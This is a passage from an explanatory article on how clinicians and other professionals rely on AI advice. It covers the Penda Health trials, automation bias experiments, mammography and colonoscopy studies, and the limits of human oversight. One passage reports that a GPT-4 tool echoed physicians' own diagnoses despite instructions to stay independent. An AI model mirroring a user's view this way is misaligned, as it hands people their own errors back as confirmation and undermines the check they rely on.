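The six physicians also read 2,000 sets of notes and gave higher ratings to those written by clinicians with the AI. These clinicians had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. In the specific kinds of care the researchers looked at, however, they were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly for a fever, diagnose high blood pressure or recognise malnutrition in children. Some of these groups were small, but the contrast adds to the suspicion that the AI improves notes more than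 it improves care. The AI cost 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents.

Serious events were too rare to show much about safety. There were 14 hospitalisations or deaths with the AI and 17 without it, and the reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Alastair Denniston, another investigator, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that AI can be integrated safely without undermining clinicians' autonomy. The paper is more guarded and includes a warning not to treat the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

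### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Slightly more patients had treatment failures with the AI, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. WEMU reports this drop in odds as a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

The likely reason is that the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and clinicians work at particular clinics. At Zimmerman, the largest clinic in the trial, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the AI and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will have more failures even if the AI has no effect.

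An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go. The AI reduces failures by a quarter at both:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) |

The AI looks harmful in the bottom row only because three-quarters of its patients came from the clinic where treatment often fails. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and an adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients within each clinic. In the trial, Agweyu and colleagues also allowed for differences between clinicians, which matters because one clinician with many patients and many failures can move the raw total.

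The researchers estimated the effect separately for each clinic, and 14 of the 16 estimates favoured the AI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The adjusted result is a better guide, but it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

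The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest neutral. The 4.2% isn't directly comparable with the 7.8% rate of harmful answers from the button version, because the two reviews used different reviewers and questions, and this one covered only red alerts.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these 1,000 cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). In at least 484 of those, the clinician had followed the advice at least in part, since clinicians rejected it outright in only 232 cases overall. Because so few alerts were unsafe, most of these clinicians had presumably carried out some of a good recommendation and left the rest undone.

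This is underreliance, and it continued after the switch to automatic checks. Clinicians now received advice on visits in which they would not have requested it, but they still did not follow much of it.

### What the case leaves open

Penda never randomised clinicians between the button and the automatic check. Both studies of the automatic version compared it with no AI, and the button version had no comparison group. Because there is no estimate of how many errors the button prevented, it is unclear how much of the 16% and 13% reductions came from making the check automatic.

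Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of the design. Penda rewrote the instructions to the model, adding summaries of clinical guidelines and details of its own clinics. It replaced paragraphs of text with short, colour-coded advice at each stage of the visit. During the OpenAI study it added the coaching and the rankings. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the study used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the later trial used a version from May 2025. Staff also had another year's experience of working with AI.

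The trial may have understated the effect of the alerts for a different reason. It began four days after the OpenAI study ended, in the same network of clinics, and the researchers assigned clinicians to groups again. Some clinicians in the group without the AI had presumably used it for the previous eleven weeks. If they had learned to avoid the mistakes it pointed out, they would have kept avoiding them during the trial, making the two groups look more alike.

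To isolate the effect of having to ask, Penda would need to give some clinicians a button to request a check and others automatic alerts, with the same model, instructions and coaching for both. If the AI also ran in shadow mode for the clinicians with the button, silently checking every visit, researchers could count the red alerts it would have shown in visits where nobody clicked and see how many of those patients were treated wrongly.

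## Does having to ask protect people from wrong advice?

Penda's records can't show whether having to click made clinicians more careful with the advice. Experiments can test this more directly, because researchers choose when the AI is wrong and how people access its answers.

A doctor who has to ask for advice isn't exposed to wrong advice in cases where she doesn't ask. Having to ask might also lower her adoption of wrong advice, meaning how often she follows it once she has seen it (*w* in the earlier model). She will often have thought about the case before asking, so she may judge the answer more critically.

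But people could also be more likely to adopt wrong advice when they have to ask for it, and not only because those who ask tend to be unsure of themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that people may resist unsolicited advice when it contradicts their first idea. A doctor might therefore reject a wrong recommendation that appeared unprompted but accept the same one if she had asked for it.

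Having to ask for advice also doesn't ensure that people form their own judgment first. A doctor can paste a patient's notes into a request-only assistant before she has formed any view of the case. By contrast, the safety net in the German mammography study showed alerts without a request, but only after the radiologist had judged the images.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists, diagnostic time-outs and the requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative interrupt snap judgments. Buçinca and colleagues thought AI advice needed something similar. They suspected that people rarely work through each suggestion and its explanation, and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is.

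In the experiment, 199 people recruited online answered questions about photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the questions. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that had little carbohydrate to begin with.

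The researchers compared working without AI, seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and three forcing designs. In the "on demand" design, the suggestion appeared only if participants clicked a button. In the "update" design, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In the "wait" design, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

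| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Gave the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the right answer despite wrong advice, though they still did far worse on those questions than people with no AI. Across all questions, forcing was no better than showing the advice at once. Since it helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, people probably did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right. The averages imply that they answered roughly 67% of those questions correctly, against 72% when the advice was shown at once. Forcing seems to have made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

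The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the 27% is a result for all three together, not for having to ask alone. Only about 44 people used each design, too few to show that the designs are equally good. The 64% and 48% are the shares of people who gave the AI's wrong answer, whether or not they had looked at it. In the "update" and "wait" designs everyone saw the advice, so any improvement there must come from people following it less often. In the "on demand" design it could come entirely from people who never pressed the button.

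Forcing was also unpopular, and people performed best against wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing worked better for people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition and measure with a questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of participants who chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best substitute from 2% to 11% in the half who scored higher on this trait. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

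Another experiment from the same laboratory suggests that on-demand AI help affects some people more than others. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people chose exercise plans for fictional clients with several kinds of AI help. When the help was on demand, participants with a low need for cognition were unlikely to press the button, so they were protected from most of the AI's mistakes but got little benefit when it was right.

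The researchers then trained software to decide, question by question, whether to offer no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a full recommendation or a button for requesting advice. When they trained it for accuracy, it mostly withheld help where the AI was wrong and gave a full recommendation where the AI was right. In one test, people with a high need for cognition who got this treatment scored 75%, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people working alone. So limiting exposure to AI advice in the right cases can help a lot. But the software had information on whether each of the AI's answers was correct, and a doctor deciding whether to press a button doesn't have that information.

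The same study also suggests that lack of thought isn't the only reason people follow bad advice. Participants were misled most often when the AI gave only an explanation and they had to work out the recommendation themselves. Yet people with a low need for cognition learned more about the task when the software relied mainly on explanations. They were apparently thinking about the explanations, some of which were misleading.

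### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who consult a request-only tool late in a case have already partly made up their minds, so experiments in which people decide before seeing the advice are relevant even if they don't have to ask for it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment with 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with help from an AI.

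The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its answers so that it was correct on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, then 50%, and finally none. Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

As the AI got worse, the physicians' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block of ten sounds to 58.3% in the last. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, physicians who decided first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

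Initial answers from the physicians who decided first were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the decline. From the second block onwards, their final answers were less accurate than their initial ones, so some physicians must have dropped a right answer after seeing the AI's. By the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer matched the AI's. In that block, the final answers of the group that decided first matched the AI's on 48% of the sounds.

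The physicians' confidence may help explain why. In the group that decided first, confidence in the initial answers fell sooner than trust in the AI did, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that physicians who had heard the 96% figure responded to disagreement by doubting themselves. Few physicians noticed that the AI had become less reliable, even though in the last block the picture of the heart sound on the screen came from a different recording. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly.

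This is good evidence that deciding first doesn't reliably protect people from a failing AI. It is weaker evidence that deciding first makes things worse, because each group had only 24 physicians and their scores in the last block varied widely. The AI also failed faster and more completely than most medical software would.

With a more accurate AI, doctors may lose some of the benefit by deciding first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians difficult written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its own analysis with the physician's. Physicians who wrote down their own answers first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, but the difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance.

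Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. The AI alone averaged 87% over the whole task, so its advice was mostly good, and the trial mainly tested whether physicians would take it. In the group that answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

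Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's answers shifted towards the physician's. They compared 29 cases from each group. When the physician answered first, all three of her diagnoses also appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened even though the AI had instructions to disregard her answers. A doctor who asks a chatbot "I think this is gout, do you agree?" may therefore get her own opinion back. Thinking first would then leave her less protected against her own mistakes, even if it helped her catch the AI's.

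There is better evidence that looking at the facts first weakens the AI's influence. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people gave their opinions of products sold on Amazon, such as a camera and a dog leash. They read customer reviews and an AI summary of customer opinion, in one order or the other. The summary changed opinions more when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same effect either way. Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summaries, but they often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them.

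Liking a dog leash is a matter of taste, so this experiment can't show that the later summary led to better judgments. The heart-sound study seems to suggest the opposite, but its physicians had reason to believe the AI was better than they were. Reviews are also easier to interpret than heart sounds. Deciding first may protect people mainly when the evidence is clear enough for them to stick to their own reading of it.

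### Asking for a second opinion

In the experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people asked for a check on the AI's advice instead of the advice itself. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and always saw the AI's answer. In the first two experiments, some also saw a second opinion on every review. These participants followed wrong AI advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or another AI.

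Lu and colleagues noticed that second opinions often did harm by disagreeing with the AI when it was right. In a third experiment, with 336 people, they let some participants request a second opinion only when they wanted one. As a group, people with this option still relied less on wrong advice but rejected more right advice. Those who asked at least once, however, relied less on wrong advice than comparable people without the option, and did not reject more right advice. They did better in this way only when the second opinions agreed with the AI most of the time.

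That is encouraging, but it comes from one version of one experiment and from people who had chosen to ask, who may have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers could not measure. It also concerns a button beside advice that is always shown, so a doctor can doubt the advice before she presses the button. With a request-only assistant, she sees the AI's answer only after asking, and she may have nothing to check it against.

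### Doctors who consult a chatbot when they choose

Two trials gave doctors optional AI advice that included deliberate errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports the first, the trial of 44 doctors that Sánchez reviewed. The doctors were recruited in Pakistan, and all had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for the six cases and could use ChatGPT and their usual sources.

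The doctors who got the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors who got the errors also chose the right first diagnosis less often, by 18 points. These figures are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered reasoning scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases that had them.

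So even a course on the chatbot's weaknesses was not enough to protect these doctors. But the 14 points don't measure only the adoption of the chatbot's advice, because the average also includes doctors who didn't consult it on a flawed case.

The same team (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases and optional advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests and, for its advice on each case, a traffic-light colour and a score averaged from the ratings of three other language models. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who got the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

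The physicians in both groups chose when to consult the AI, so having to ask does not explain the gain. It came from the cues, which were in effect an automatic check on the advice by other models. The check may catch fewer errors outside the trial, because the researchers had planted these errors, and similar models may share the ones ChatGPT makes by itself. Like the earlier trial, this one had no group without AI, so the 7.6 points are a gain over advice without cues, not over doctors working alone. They also should not be subtracted from the 14 points of the earlier trial, which used a different model and different doctors.

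### Cognitive surrender

The clearest numbers on optional advice come from a series of experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). Participants were given seven puzzles from a test in which the obvious answer is wrong. Some worked alone, while others could use a ChatGPT window beside each puzzle as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation either way.

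In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants who had the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong.

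Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting the AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps control of the problem. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers by nearly 12 points, and those who got more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. However, surrender is an interpretation of these results, and some participants may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

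The 79.8% also overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on their own. The loss in accuracy is a fairer measure. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 points on average. Assuming that access made no difference to people who didn't open the chat, each consultation lowered accuracy by about 27 points. The later experiments support this assumption, since people who opened the chat once or never scored about as well as people who had no chatbot.

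Even so, access to this unreliable chatbot helped on balance. Participants' accuracy rose 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell 14 when it was wrong, so if it were right half the time, they would solve about 51% of the puzzles, against 46% alone. This benefit depends on the puzzles being hard enough that people usually fail them, and the balance would be worse in work that people usually get right.

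In the second experiment, time pressure made little difference to how often people asked the chat for help or followed its wrong answers. Participants with 30 seconds per puzzle opened the chat on 50% of puzzles and followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 54% and 75% for participants without a time limit.

### Exposure and adoption

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much having to ask protects people. In the first Wharton experiment, people opened the chat on 53% of the puzzles on which it was wrong and followed it on 80% of those, so they accepted a wrong answer from it on about 42% of such puzzles. If the wrong answer had appeared every time and people had followed it just as often, they would have accepted it on 80%. By this estimate, having to ask cut the number of wrong answers people accepted by nearly half, but only because they saw fewer of them. The true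 reduction is probably smaller, because people who seldom opened the chat trusted AI less and would presumably have rejected more of its answers if they had seen them.

People were about as likely to open the chat on puzzles where it was right (54%) as on puzzles where it was wrong, because they couldn't tell in advance how good its answer would be. They therefore missed right answers about as often as they avoided wrong ones.

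There is little evidence that having to ask lowers adoption. The 2021 "on demand" design comes closest to a direct test, but its results could come from people who never pressed the button. The 80% in the Wharton experiment is higher than the 64% who gave the AI's wrong answer when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed it at once. The tasks differed too much to prove that people are more gullible about advice they have asked for, but the comparison doesn't suggest they are less so. Clinicians at Penda also followed harmful advice that they had clicked to see, though how often is uncertain. The most reasonable estimate is that having to ask reduces exposure to the extent that people don't ask, and leaves *w* roughly unchanged.

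If having to ask protects clinicians from wrong advice, that protection shrinks as they use the tool more. Penda's button became popular, and a clinician who clicks it on every visit sees as many wrong suggestions as she would if the panel were always open.

Adoption of wrong advice fell much more clearly when people had a reason to check it and got feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third Wharton experiment, participants who were paid for each correct answer and told immediately whether they were right rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants without payment or feedback. The paid group also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

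Payment and feedback didn't remove the harm from wrong advice. Participants who received both were right 64% of the time on one puzzle without the chatbot, but they solved only 46% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong. The feedback would also be hard to reproduce in a clinic, because participants learned whether they were right as soon as they answered, while doctors often wait much longer.

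## Does a person's final say catch the errors that remain?

When an AI gives wrong advice, the patient depends on the doctor to reject it. The usual argument for giving the doctor the final say is that she checks the AI's output before anything happens, so fewer mistakes reach patients than if the AI acted alone. This assumes that she can see the error, has the skill to judge it, has the time and authority to act, and is responsible for the result, which gives her a reason to check carefully.

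The argument also leaves out a cost, because a person who can reject wrong advice can reject right advice too. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share a of yes-or-no decisions. The doctor corrects a share k of those mistakes, and she wrongly overrides the AI in a share r of the decisions it got right. Compared with letting the AI decide alone, her final say reduces errors only if

a·k > (1 − a)·r

In the earlier invented example, the AI alone makes 75 errors per 1,000 cases. A doctor who sees its advice on every case corrects 27 of them, so k is 36%. She also wrongly overrides it in 21 of the other 925 cases, so r is about 2.3%. Her final say prevents a net 6 errors per 1,000 cases. If the AI improved until it was wrong in only 1% of cases and she still corrected 36% of its mistakes, she would add more errors than she removed if she wrongly overrode 4 in every 1,000 right answers. A hospital might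 still want her to have the final say if the mistakes she catches are more serious than the ones she adds.

### Seeing the error

The best-known experiment on whether professionals notice an AI's mistakes comes from breast screening. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. What they took to be an AI suggested a rating for each scan. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of scans correctly:

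| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Every scan came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 scans the radiologists would have misjudged without one. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a later British study, included that comparison. Ten readers from the national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. The software did not mark 14 of the cancers. The median reader found 71% of those 14 without the AI and 39% with it.

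The extra misses were omission errors. Readers who checked the AI independently would have missed about 29% of the cancers it missed, as they did on their own, but these readers missed 61%. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these scans when the AI was on (0.44 compared with 0.47), which suggests that the readers searched a little less actively.

The readers coped better with false alarms. On 14 scans of healthy women that the software had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI and only 21% without it. Low suspicion scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such scan on which the software's scores were only 35 and 10 out of 100. The researchers advise software makers to focus on reducing missed cancers without adding more marks. Scans with four or more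 marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for scans with none.

This was a pilot study with only ten readers, and the AI was wrong on nearly half of the scans. All of them read with the AI second, so other changes over the six weeks could have contributed. But an earlier eye-tracking study makes the attention explanation more plausible. According to Hall (2025), 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms looked longer at the areas containing lesions when they had AI. Their overall ability to tell cancers from healthy scans improved by 4%, though sensitivity and specificity did not differ. Marks that draw attention to the right place help readers, but they may also draw it away from areas the software left unmarked.

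Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer may do little to stop radiologists from following its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists followed the altered rating in 36% of cases when they saw it first, and in 34% when they had already given their own. Deciding first also gave little protection to the physicians in the heart-sound study.

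Pesapane's team then added heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The share of wrong ratings that radiologists followed fell by half, to about 17% in both conditions. Practice may explain some of the drop, because everyone used the heatmaps last. The researchers had also planted the errors by altering the AI's ratings, not the AI itself. If the heatmaps still reflected its original analysis, they could have revealed the planted errors. The heatmap for a genuine mistake would probably support the mistake.

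Experiments like these include many AI errors so that there are enough to measure. In ordinary screening the errors are rarer, and the AI's help may outweigh them. The best evidence for this is the Swedish MASAI trial, in which radiologists using AI found more cancers with less reading. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each woman's scans. The software also marked suspicious findings.

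With fewer people reading the mammograms, radiologists might have missed more cancers. Some cancers are found between screenings, either because radiologists missed them or because they grew afterwards. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard reading by two radiologists, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as the researchers had set out to do.

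Screening found 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. The higher share in the AI group comes mostly from the extra cancers that radiologists found at screening, since the difference in later cancers could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, and Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

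MASAI's results are compatible with the experiments, since radiologists can accept many of an AI's mistakes and still do better overall with its help. But the trial is weak evidence for the value of the final say, because radiologists had it in both groups. Without a group in which the AI decided alone, the trial cannot show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

### Having the skill to judge it

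Experienced people are usually better at resisting wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 fictional breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45% when it was badly wrong. For cancers, the figures were 92% and 48%. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 91% and 89%.

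The wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the sound ones, so someone who knew the subject could probably tell they were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern with nine readers looking for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. When software wrongly marked an aneurysm, the least experienced readers rated 23% of scans "unremarkable", down from 63% without the software. The most experienced readers rated 63% "unremarkable" with or without it. Both studies were small, and in Dratsch's experiment even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the wrongly labelled scans correctly.

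A hospital that relies on experienced doctors to catch the AI's mistakes needs them to stay skilled. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge explained why they might not, though she was writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave her to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator may have become inexperienced by the time she has to take over. She also needs more skill than usual, because she has to step in when something has already gone wrong.

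Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes decisions because it makes them better than people do, people can't check them by working out the answers themselves. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. She thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would have the least practice.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published the first study of whether doctors who use AI to find polyps during colonoscopies get worse at finding them without it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021, and doctors then used it or not depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of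 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary by a Stanford gastroenterologist, raises several doubts about the study's design. The study was observational, and the earlier and later patients differed. It isn't clear that all of the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the instrument, and a hurried examination finds less. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and this strengthens the finding that detection fell. After adjusting for the recorded differences, the odds of finding an adenoma in the later group were 0.69 times those in the earlier group.

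But doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. That is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, although several trials have found that such software raises detection. The doctors may have become worse even with help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would explain part of the fall without any loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind more likely to become cancer, didn't change per colonoscopy.

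A later study didn't confirm the loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3% of patients in the three phases. After adjustment, their odds of finding one were almost the same in the last phase as in the first (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The six experienced doctors did not improve with the AI and showed no significant decline after its removal (0.93, 0.76 to 1.12).

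The Norwegian intervals are consistent with a modest loss of skill, but for the experienced doctors they make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, even if the two studies measured slightly different things. The evidence for the less experienced doctors is weaker because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The software ran throughout the inspection in both studies, so neither shows what happens to doctors who use a tool only occasionally.

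### Time, authority and bias

A person who sees an error and can judge it still has to act on it. Gaube and colleagues point out that organisations can undermine oversight with productivity targets that reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly. Staff under such targets have the authority to disagree, but doing so makes the targets harder to meet.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people use their final say to correct discrimination by an AI. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some worked with an AI that discriminated and others with one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with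 the fair AI were less biased by gender, although the participants' own biases still had some influence.

In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. This suggests that their instructions were a problem as well as their judgment. Discrimination is also hard to see in a single decision. A lender who turns down one woman may have a plausible reason, and the pattern may be visible only across hundreds of applicants. Giving overseers figures on past decisions could help, but in this experiment changing the AI helped more than having a person check it.

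Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that governments rely on human checks far more than the evidence justifies. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of a human check makes agencies and the public comfortable with algorithms they might otherwise reject. If something goes wrong, the blame can shift from the agency to the frontline official. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

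The best reply to Green is that people miss many errors but may still catch some that nothing else would. A benefits officer might know that an applicant's bank balance includes a loan for a relative's funeral, which the algorithm cannot know. Green's objection is strongest when an agency uses the officer to excuse a bad algorithm, and weaker when she has information the algorithm lacks. In either case, an agency could gather the evidence he demands by giving officers past cases with known answers, some with deliberately wrong recommendations, and measuring both the errors they corrected (k) and the right recommendations they overrode (r).

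### Bearing responsibility

People might check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society whose journal published his experiment, that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias, but his experiment didn't test this. In the Wharton puzzle experiments, participants rejected more wrong answers when they were paid for right answers and given feedback, but that is different from being blamed for mistakes.

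People can also get the blame for things they barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators got much of the blame, although a control room light had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

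If a clinic has a doctor approve each order mainly so that someone is answerable, it may be protecting itself more than its patients. This can also make the system less safe over time, because the clinic may not fix the faulty software if investigators conclude that the doctor should have caught the error.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible people feel when a system limits their choices for safety. In the experiment, 274 people recruited online watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. They had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some people with six choices and others with four, two or one. In the last video every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one.

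People given only one option, and so no meaningful choice, made faster and better decisions than everyone else. They also felt less responsible for the crash, less able to cause or prevent it, and less knowledgeable about it. People with two or four options felt as responsible as those with six, but were no more accurate.

Participants could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. This was mostly sensible, since the AI always left the correct action available in the first nine videos. The low rejection rate suggests that people would have approved a wrong action nearly as readily, although the experiment didn't test this. Approval designs resemble the one-choice condition because they offer a single proposal and a button to accept it. A doctor is usually better off than the participants, because she can reject the proposal and write her own order. But if she feels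 less responsible for an order the software drafted, she may check it less carefully than one she wrote, even though the hospital holds her responsible for both.

### When the final say works

Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions for effective oversight, three for monitoring an AI and two for intervening. Applied to a doctor who approves the painkiller orders that software drafts, they look like this:

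| Precondition | What the doctor needs |
|---|---|
| Available information | Access to the patient's record, and not only to the proposed drug and dose |
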